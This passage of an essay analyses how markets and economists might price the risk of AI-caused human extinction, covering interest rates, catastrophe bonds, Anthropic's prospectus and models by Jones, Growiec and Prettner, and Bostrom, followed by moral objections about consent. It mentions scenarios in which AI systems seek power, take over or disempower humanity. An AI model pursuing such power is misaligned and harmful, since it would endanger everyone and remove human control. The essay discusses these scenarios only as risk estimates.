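| 2% growth, 50% risk over ten years | About 9.7% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish judged that long-term real interest rates were too low for markets to expect either outcome within about 30 years. They supported the growth half of the argument with data from several countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

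Their method has a great advantage over a doom ticket, because an investor can profit before any catastrophe happens. A bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years is worth about $55 at a real rate of 2% and $41 at 3%. Someone who foresees a rise in the rate can bet against the bond and gain if its price falls when other investors start to expect a catastrophe. They have to start expecting it early enough for the money to be of use.

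The absence of high interest rates is only weak evidence against a 10% risk, because the table shows that a 10% risk over a decade adds about one percentage point. Inflation fears, government borrowing and central bank policy can all move rates by that much. The effect of Carlsmith's 5% would be too small to detect. Even explosive growth has a modest effect if investors think it is only a possibility, since a 10% chance of 30% growth next year would add a little over two points to the one-year rate. The argument does show that investors as a whole weren't confidently expecting an AI boom in the near future.

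Interest rates are hard to interpret for other reasons too. The people who take AI risk most seriously own a small share of the world's savings, and betting against bonds for years is expensive if nobody else changes their mind. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Rates can also rise because AI companies need so much capital. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Spending on that scale could raise the cost of borrowing even if every lender thought the risk of extinction was zero. We therefore couldn't tell from a rise in rates alone whether investors feared a catastrophe or hoped for an economic boom.

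### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers price disasters, but their business depends on disasters happening separately. If a thousand houses each have a 1% chance of burning down this year, and the fires are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will very rarely get more than 20. If there is instead a 1% chance of one event that would destroy all thousand houses, the insurer will get either no claims or a thousand. The average is still ten, but the insurer needs enough money to rebuild every house.

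A large AI disaster could resemble the single event, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. In its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses much smaller than a catastrophe. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies. These exclusions are weak evidence of how probable a catastrophe is, because an insurer may refuse a risk just because it can't estimate it, or because the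 claims would all arrive together.

Catastrophe bonds partly solve the problem of who pays. Investors put money into a trust in advance. If a specified disaster occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, the insurer or other sponsor takes the money. Otherwise the investors get it back, with interest and an extra payment for the risk. Insurers have sold such bonds against cyberattacks since 2023, so similar bonds for AI incidents seem plausible. If investors accepted an extra 5% a year to risk losing everything in an AI-caused disaster, this would suggest that they put the yearly chance of one at no more than roughly 5%, and probably well below that.

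Such a bond could put a price on the early part of Carlsmith's argument. The probabilities of his first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, his estimate of the chance that by 2070 AI systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Investors could trade on that risk, although the whole catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars and could cover only a small fraction of the loss. They could not usefully trade on his next step, in which the disaster grows until humanity is permanently disempowered, because the trust's assets might then be worthless or out of their reach. The remaining factor of 38% would still have to come from someone's judgment.

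Governments can cover losses that insurers can't, as the United States does for large terrorist attacks. But a government pays with taxes and borrowing, which also require a working economy.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, the closest anything had come to putting Grace's idea into practice. In it, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase was already in a September draft seen by Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. So investors had weeks to take the warning into account before they could buy a share.

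As far as the press coverage shows, Anthropic put no probability on the risk in its warning. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to say that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks without appropriate safeguards. The percentages in the coverage come from individuals. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his own p(doom) at 10% to 25%, and The Straits Times repeats Hubinger's figure of more than 10%.

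Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's prospectus was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it "unusually candid" and reports that its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Both descriptions seem fair. No earlier prospectus had gone so far, but the wording is mild for a company whose chief executive has put the risk at 10% or more. The length of a risk section is a poor guide to how likely the risks are, since companies list them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and can add pages at almost no cost.

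The shares were offered at $83 and began trading on 19 November. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* reports that they fell the next day, and by late November they were below $83, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

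The fall is not good evidence that investors had begun to worry about extinction, because the warning was two months old by then and the company had also reported an operating loss for the third quarter. Investors had said fairly plainly that they were focused on other things. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse.

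Talk of doom can even raise the price. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers fear the opposite, that alarming statements could lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. Both effects depend on what people believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

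### Why extinction cancels out

Suppose investors did care, and all of them put the chance of extinction next year at P. An Anthropic share will pay D dollars on average if humanity survives, and a government bond will pay $1. Neither is worth anything after extinction. If m is the value today of a dollar next year in a world that survives, then

share price = (1 − P)·m·D

bond price = (1 − P)·m

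Dividing one by the other cancels P and leaves D. A 10% chance that Anthropic alone goes bankrupt would lower its share price by 10% relative to the bond, so comparing the two prices reveals the risk of bankruptcy. A 10% chance that everybody dies would lower the prices of the share, the bond and every other asset in the same proportion, so comparing them can't reveal that risk. That leaves only the price of the bond itself, which sets the interest rate, but there the effect of P is hard to separate from the effects of impatience and growth.

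The cancellation is incomplete if Anthropic earns most in the worlds that are also the most dangerous. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress pays $200 but carries a 40% risk of extinction, while slow progress pays $50 and carries no risk. Without the danger, the average payout would be $125. Among the worlds that survive, it is about $106, so the danger lowers Anthropic's price by 15% relative to the bond. But an outsider who sees the lower price cannot tell whether investors fear extinction or merely expect slower sales.

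The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) makes the investor's side of this argument. Shareholders will profit if the fears are overblown, and the loss of their savings won't matter if the fears are right. Buying the shares is therefore compatible with almost any p(doom). The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* adds that the shares may be just as worthless if AI goes so well that money stops mattering. This is more doubtful, since people in a rich future might still compete for land or influence, and a stake in the leading AI company might help them compete. If the claim is right, though, the share price reflects only the futures in which AI neither causes a catastrophe nor makes money irrelevant, and investors could value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion while thinking those futures fairly unlikely.

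Even if a share price did reflect the risk, it would leave out most of the loss, because it would include only the money shareholders could lose and not the value of their lives or anyone else's.

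## How economists weigh the risk against the gains

Economists can include those lives in the calculation by using the $10 million value of a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that this is more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, the payment can be too, at roughly 5% of GDP a year.

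Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly as large a sum during the Covid-19 pandemic. In response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, they cut their economic activity enough to reduce GDP by about 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

He admits that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. If losing 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 per person, had removed a 0.3% risk of death, the implied value of a life would be about $1.1 million, much lower than $10 million. Part of the gap exists because Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose. An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues estimated that people would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Covid does show that a rich country can bear a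 cost of 4% of GDP for a year or so.

### What the spending buys

Knowing what it would be worth to remove a risk doesn't tell a government how much to spend, because the money may not remove it. Jones therefore built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep adding to safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, this gives

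s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which it falls when safety spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones sets η at 0.01, a cautious value, and δ at 1%, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

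In the fuller version, spending brings diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

The risk starts at δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The constant a sets how quickly spending x removes that share. In Jones's main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. In this case, Jones also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and gives no weight to future generations.

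With these inputs, the best amount to spend in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if either the initial risk is 0.5% or a life is worth $5 million. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population as large as today's, with each of those lives worth twice as much. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with initial risks between zero and 2% and a wide range of other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low and the spending did little to reduce it.

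These results seem to contain a mistake. With GDP at $85,000 per person, 15.8% is about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. In the model, this much spending lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even eliminating the half of the risk that spending can remove would be worth only $50,000. The likely cause is that the equation compares the value of a remaining life with the cost of giving up consumption for one year, although people give it up for ten.

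If the cost is counted for all ten years, the main case no longer justifies any spending, and the initial risk has to exceed about 2.4% to justify any. The 15.8% is then the optimal amount for a risk of 10%. The 1.8% from the simpler equation has the same problem, and would be about 0.18% a year over a decade. Jones kept these equations in the March 2025 version, but changed "likely optimal" to "could be optimal" when describing the 1.8%.

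Jones's broader claim that society spends too little on AI safety can survive this correction. His formula assumes that the first dollar is not much more effective than the billionth, which is pessimistic for a field that has had little money. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion a year on safety for ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone's death by about three in 100,000. The case for the spending depends on whether the programme could do that, which nobody has measured. Even a 10% probability of catastrophe would not justify paying for research that wouldn't work.

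### How much risk faster growth can justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones instead asked how high a one-off risk of human extinction people should accept from AI if it would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with θ, which also appeared in the interest rate formula. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if θ is 3, an eighth. Such small changes in θ have a large effect because, when θ is above 1, the good that any amount of money can do has a limit.

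A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Take a person with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million. Each year is then worth $250,000, or about 4.5 times average consumption. Suppose AI either kills this person or raises their income, and that without AI their income stays the same. They should accept a risk x as long as

(1 − x) × value of life with AI > value of life without it

The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

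| What AI brings if it goes well | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income doubles | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Income rises tenfold | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| Unlimited income | Any risk below 100% | 18% | 10% |
| Remaining lifespan doubles, same income | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When θ is 3, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than a doubling of income. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from more wealth, and must survive to benefit from it.

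Longer life works differently because both sides of the gamble are in years of life. An extra 40 years at the same income is worth exactly as much as the 40 years at stake, so a person who values every year equally would accept a coin toss, whatever the value of θ. (Most people would not, which is a good reason to doubt that they value every year equally.)

Jones's results follow this pattern, though the details differ because the economy in his model also grows without AI. With θ at 1, people accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for faster growth. In the most cautious case he tabulates, they accept about 2%. If AI also doubles life expectancy, even cautious people accept a risk above 10%. So the case for taking a large risk depends much more on what AI might do for medicine than for incomes.

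The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already answered a similar question. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. This is a price in the sense of willingness to pay, but measured in risk instead of money. Much of that risk would fall on people who care less about the answers than he does.

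### A planner acting for everyone

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put Jones's question to an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity as a whole. (In practice, a handful of competing companies will probably decide.) If AI never takes over, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. If an AI takes over and shares human goals, growth might reach 30%, and if it doesn't share them, everyone dies at once. The planner adds up the value of consumption in all future years, giving less weight to later ones. If W₀ is the total without a takeover and W is the total with a friendly one, the highest risk the planner will accept is

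p = 1 − W₀ / W

This limit falls very fast as θ rises when the growth rate is 30% and the discount rate is 3% a year. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with a different subsistence level.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk | With subsistence at 1/47 of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | 1.2% |

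Growiec and Prettner think 1.5 is realistic, so their main result is that humanity should not build such an AI unless the risk is below 0.28%. The estimates from nearly every survey of AI researchers are far above that.

However, the 0.28% limit depends heavily on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live. The planner gives life zero value at subsistence, and Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, as if someone on $47,000 a year could survive on $1. At that distance from subsistence, people with θ at 1.5 already have almost all the well-being that money can provide, so growth would add little. If subsistence is $1,000 a year instead, the limit rises to about 9%. A cautious planner would still refuse many, but not all, of the risks that researchers describe.

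The discount rate can also produce strange results. With θ at 1.5, the same planner would accept certain human extinction in exchange for 30% growth, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the total value of the future, so the planner considers certain extinction in 196 years about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Few people would agree, and a planner with a lower discount rate would require a much later date.

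Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. They set θ at 1 here, since at higher values the planner would give up nearly everything. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption grows at 30% a year in the safe future, so people would be back at their starting level after seven years.

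Even a very small risk can command a high price if it lasts. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption but never exceeds one in a million. A planner would give up 1% of consumption every year to avoid this risk at a 3% discount rate, and 78% at a 0.2% rate. The more patient planner gives up more to avoid the same risk because the future counts for much more at a lower discount rate. The size of that future is hard to take seriously as economics, since 30% growth for a century would multiply consumption by about 10 trillion.

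Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that about $50 million went into reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their exact percentages deserve little weight. They call the field "uncharted territory", and their model uses a single number, θ, to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk they will bear, though there is no good reason why these should be the same. But $50 million, about 15 cents for each American, is so little that their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

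### Counting years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves money out and counts the years of life that people alive today can expect. On average they have about 40 left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that goes well would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

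(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom compares the choice to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, people will still die, as about 170,000 do every day. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a world without superintelligence as safe. But the 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

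The 97% limit also comes from counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit then falls to 44%. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, at the middle rate Bostrom takes from health economics, it falls to about 35%. These are still enormous risks, but the calculation supports 97% much less strongly than it first appears to.

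Bostrom has since told a critic online that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that it leaves out many other things that matter, such as who gains and who loses. The misunderstanding is not surprising, because his paper has a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The critic's main objection was moral, and concerned what others would lose for the sake of those extra years.

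The rest of the paper deals with a more useful question, which is how long to wait. Suppose the chance of disaster is p₀ today and safety research lowers it at a steady rate r. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. To include a discount rate, add it to m₀ + r. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

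| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay, 3% discount rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Without discounting, delays should be longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a few years are enough. Discounting favours longer delays because most of the extra life lies centuries ahead, so its value falls far more than the value of the years people would lose in a disaster. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also much better than life today, because people who discount the future then want the better life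 sooner.

With 5% progress and no discounting, launching after the best delay under Bostrom's formula still has about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. The risk is this high because the model counts only people alive now, and another decade of research would come too late for many of them.

The average also obscures a conflict between old and young. With the same 50% initial risk and 5% progress, a person who expects to live 10 more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait nearly 15 years. Some theories of justice recommend giving extra weight to the old and the sick because they are worse off, which would make the best date earlier. Parents and grandparents might reasonably want a later date for the sake of the children.

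Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their research. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing, in many cases for a few months or a few years. If researchers can also run safety tests during the pause, the developer should use the results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance.

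This is plausible, but it requires someone who can stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that a leading company is now at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for long. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as driving the work into secret or military programmes, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Stretching a price for small risks

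The calculations by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner apply ordinary economic values to an event that nobody has bought or sold protection against. Economists estimate one of these values, the value of a statistical life, mainly from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, where the added risk of death is often around one in 10,000 a year. Applying it to a 1% chance of catastrophe means extrapolating to a risk a hundred times larger, and a 10% chance is a thousand times larger.

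If the price rose in proportion to the risk, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk of death and $10 million to avoid certain death. Most people don't have $1 million, so as the risk grows, the amount they can pay falls further below the proportional price. The amount they would demand to accept the risk rises further above it, and there may be no sum large enough for certain death.

For small risks the two amounts should be close, so economists can often ignore the difference. For a 10% risk of death the difference could be huge, and a government has to decide which amount to use. The relevant figure is what people can afford if the public must pay developers to be careful, but the much larger sum people would demand if developers must pay the public for permission. Economics can't settle that choice, because it depends on whether developers have a right to impose the risk or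 the public has a right to refuse it.

The price also depends on income. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are lower in poor countries, because people there have less to spend on safety. A global total calculated this way would count the death of an American as a much greater loss than the death of a Nigerian. Jones avoids the problem by considering only an average American, but an AI catastrophe would kill people everywhere.

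A more basic difficulty is that extinction involves losses that separate deaths don't. A worker who accepts a dangerous job knows that, if they die, their children will probably live on and somebody will remember them. Extinction would take all of that away too, and the worker's wage doesn't measure its value. Growiec and Prettner argue that evolution should have made people more averse to shared risks than to private ones, because a family line can survive many individual deaths if the survivors have more children, but it can't survive everyone dying at once.

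These problems mostly suggest that $10 million a life is too low a price for extinction. But people can pay only so much, however highly they value their lives, and that limit pushes the price down. The method gives a rough idea of the stakes when the risk is 1%, but the figure of $1 million a head at 10% suggests that the method no longer works at that level of risk.

### When the price has no limit

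In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that a calculation of this kind can fail more completely. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount people should be willing to give up today to protect the future can be infinite if extreme disasters are not rare enough.

Suppose, for example, that θ is 2, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose also that the chance of falling below a tenth is 1%, the chance of falling below a hundredth is 0.01%, and so on. Each further tenfold fall is 100 times less likely but makes a saved dollar worth 100 times more, so each adds the same amount to the value of a dollar saved for the future. There are infinitely many such falls to count, so the total is infinite.

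In general, let the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of today's level be c^k. The average value of a dollar saved for the future, compared with a dollar today, is then

k / (k − θ)

as long as k is greater than θ, and infinite otherwise. With θ at 2, the answer is 3 if k is 3, and 21 if k is 2.1. Nobody could tell those two values of k apart from historical data, because the difference lies in disasters that have never happened. Weitzman argued that this is the normal situation. People who must learn about a risk from limited evidence can't rule out the extremes, and their uncertainty alone can be enough to make k too small.

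William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. But people cross roads and drive cars, which they would never do if they placed an infinite value on avoiding a tiny chance of the worst outcome. Economists usually deal with this by assuming a limit on how bad the outcome can be, but then the price depends largely on where they set the limit.

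Extinction provides a floor of this kind. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, gives death a value of zero, so the most anyone can lose is the value of the life they would have had. As long as that value is finite, the price of avoiding extinction is finite too. The dismal theorem therefore applies more naturally to catastrophes that leave people alive in terrible poverty, or in conditions worse than death. Some existential catastrophes are of this kind, and these models leave them out.

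The gains from AI can also be infinite in these models. In Growiec and Prettner's table, a planner with θ at 0.7 accepts any risk below 100%, because endless 30% growth has infinite value, and so does even a tiny chance of it. If a patient planner also gives infinite value to the future without AI, the two futures can't be ranked. When a model implies that any price is worth paying or any risk is worth taking, the infinity usually comes from an assumption about worlds far outside anyone's experience, which is a poor basis for either choice.

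### From 0.1% to 10%

The estimates in the surveys and tournaments run from well below 1% to well above 10%, so it matters how the recommendations change across that range.

| Calculation | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life, payment per American | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Jones's main case, share of GDP each year for ten years | 0% | 15.8% | About 40% |
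| The same, with all ten years of cost counted | 0% | 0% | 15.8% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1, share of consumption each year for ever | 2% | 19% | 87.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5, build the AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom, no discounting, risk falling by 5% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |

In Jones's analysis, whether to spend anything at all depends on the probability, and correcting for the ten years of cost raises the threshold for spending from below 1% to above 2%. The median superforecaster's estimate and the median AI researcher's estimate fall on opposite sides of the corrected threshold. In Bostrom's analysis, the choice of estimate within the range makes no difference if progress is 5% a year, because only an initial risk of about 32% or more would justify any delay. Faster progress can justify a delay at lower risks, but at a risk of 10%, even progress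 of 20% a year justifies waiting only about five weeks.

Better estimates of the probability would only partly settle whether to build the AI, because the choice of θ can matter more. Raising the estimated risk from 0.1% to 10% multiplies it by 100, but in Growiec and Prettner's model, raising θ from 1 to 2 divides the highest acceptable risk by about 40,000. Two economists who agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 5% could therefore still disagree about whether to build the AI, and learning more about AI might not resolve their disagreement.

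## Moral objections to trading the risk for capability

Suppose the two economists agreed on the probability, θ and every other input, and calculated from their model that the AI should be built. The people who would bear the risk could still object that nobody had asked them, that others would collect the gains, or that survival shouldn't be traded. These objections can't be resolved by a better estimate of the probability, because they concern whether the exchange would be legitimate.

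### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He admits that nobody has a reliable probability for a new AI model, as the passengers do for their ride, and that a model can do far more good than saving five minutes but could also kill far more people. But the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

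A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, doubts that this rule can work for a whole population. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal could stop any project that affects many people, and most of the technical progress that made societies rich would never have happened. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk against their will, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent.

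Defenders of AI development can reply that people routinely impose risks on each other. Cars kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, including pedestrians who never agreed to the danger, and people who live near a power station rarely get to choose whether it runs. In 2003 Hansson proposed a test that could allow both: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably passes, because pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, may well drive too, and can usually claim compensation from a careless driver.

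AI development currently does much worse on this test. The risk of dying on an American road is about 1 in 8,500 a year, while Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or roughly 90 times as much. Hardly anyone builds advanced AI, so most people would bear the risk without imposing a similar one in return. Nobody could claim compensation for extinction. The strongest point in AI's favour is the advantage it might bring, since cures for common diseases would help nearly everyone if companies shared them widely.

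Delay also leads to deaths, and the people who die waiting for a cure have not consented to wait. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that people sue the factory that gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Another replied that a government-enforced pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. A company that delays its own model seems closer to the retired scientist, while a government that forbids the model is closer to the gunman. But the surgery comparison leaves out the danger to people outside the operating theatre. Most people would want somebody to stop an operation that had a 1% chance of burning down the hospital.

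Häggström's alternative to individual consent is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He has since suggested a solid majority of the world's population as the minimum. No institution could hold such a vote, and a majority can't really consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. Older people who wanted to launch could outvote younger people who wanted to wait, and put them at risk. Still, a majority's consent would be far more than any AI company has now. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence, so the companies might well lose such a vote.

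### Who gains when the average rises

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper on when to launch a superintelligence never mentions consent. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that working out what would benefit a patient is useful whoever makes the final decision. He expects the real decision about AI to come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate", and wants to know which way people should push them. That is a reasonable purpose for a calculation, but a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while launching a superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

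Bostrom's basic calculation uses the average life expectancy of everyone alive, which can rise even if it falls for most people. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 billionaires would get the promised 1,400 years. The average would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which under Bostrom's formula would justify a risk of only about 1 in 78,000.

A larger elite makes the problem much worse. Suppose 3% of people would get 1,400 years and everyone else would keep their 40. The average after a successful launch would be about 81 years. If the launch had a 40% chance of killing everyone, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to about 48, but for 97% of people it would fall from 40 to 24.

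Another reader pointed out that the basic calculation does not distinguish between two deals. The first carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years. The second kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. Both give an average of 42 more years of life, slightly more than the current 40. Most people would call the second deal monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors could have children.

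Bostrom replied that the deals may differ morally even if the numbers match. Killing a random part of the population might be worse than allowing technological progress to continue. It would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians care about even when everyone faced the same risk. The point about inequality is fair, but the distinction between killing and allowing seems to count against an early launch, because a company whose AI kills everyone would be responsible for the killing, while a company that waits would be allowing people to die of diseases it didn't cause.

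Bostrom's paper also leaves out people not yet born. This surprised Häggström, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make future generations central to the study of existential risk. Bostrom can point to the restriction to people alive today if anyone calls his conclusion reckless, but Häggström worries that policymakers will forget it and remember the argument for speed.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this narrow view, all things considered. He gives it some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each influence a decision. He also argued that governments behave more like guardians of their present citizens than of every person who might ever live. A reader objected that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, since a government can spend most of its budget on the living and still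 regard the end of its country as a disaster.

Giving a little weight to future people can change the best launch date a lot. One reader reran Bostrom's model with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| | Best date for people alive today | Date if they give up 10% of their life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8 months | 11 years |
| Average life expectancy | 1,120 years | 1,008 years |
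| Chance that the launch kills everyone | About 19% | About 6% |
| Share of people alive today who die while waiting | About 2% | About 24% |

The longer wait would cut the chance of extinction by two thirds, and people alive today would still expect to live about 25 times as long as they do now. That looks worthwhile overall, but the sacrifice would fall mostly on the quarter of the population who would die before the launch, many of them old or ill.

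It's also unclear how much people care about the distant future. A reader who doubted that they care much pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues. Participants who were asked a plain question about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad, though more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. Häggström expects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he considers it paternalistic to overrule them for their own good. His prediction is a plausible guess that a survey could test.

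### Whether survival and capability can be compared

Some people object to comparing survival with capability at all because they consider the two incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Asking how much capability makes up for a 1% risk of extinction would then be like asking how many good meals make up for betraying a friend. Survival also seems special because people need it to enjoy anything else.

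The usual reply is that every decision to release a model or hold it back implies a rate of exchange. Let B be the benefit of a successful release, S the loss from extinction and p the risk. Releasing the model makes sense only if

(1 − p)·B > p·S

A company that releases a model with a 1% risk is therefore acting as if S were less than 99 times B. If it holds back a model with the same benefit and a 3% risk, it is acting as if S were more than about 32 times B. Together, the two decisions imply a value for survival between about 32 and 99 times the benefit, even if nobody at the company has written one down.

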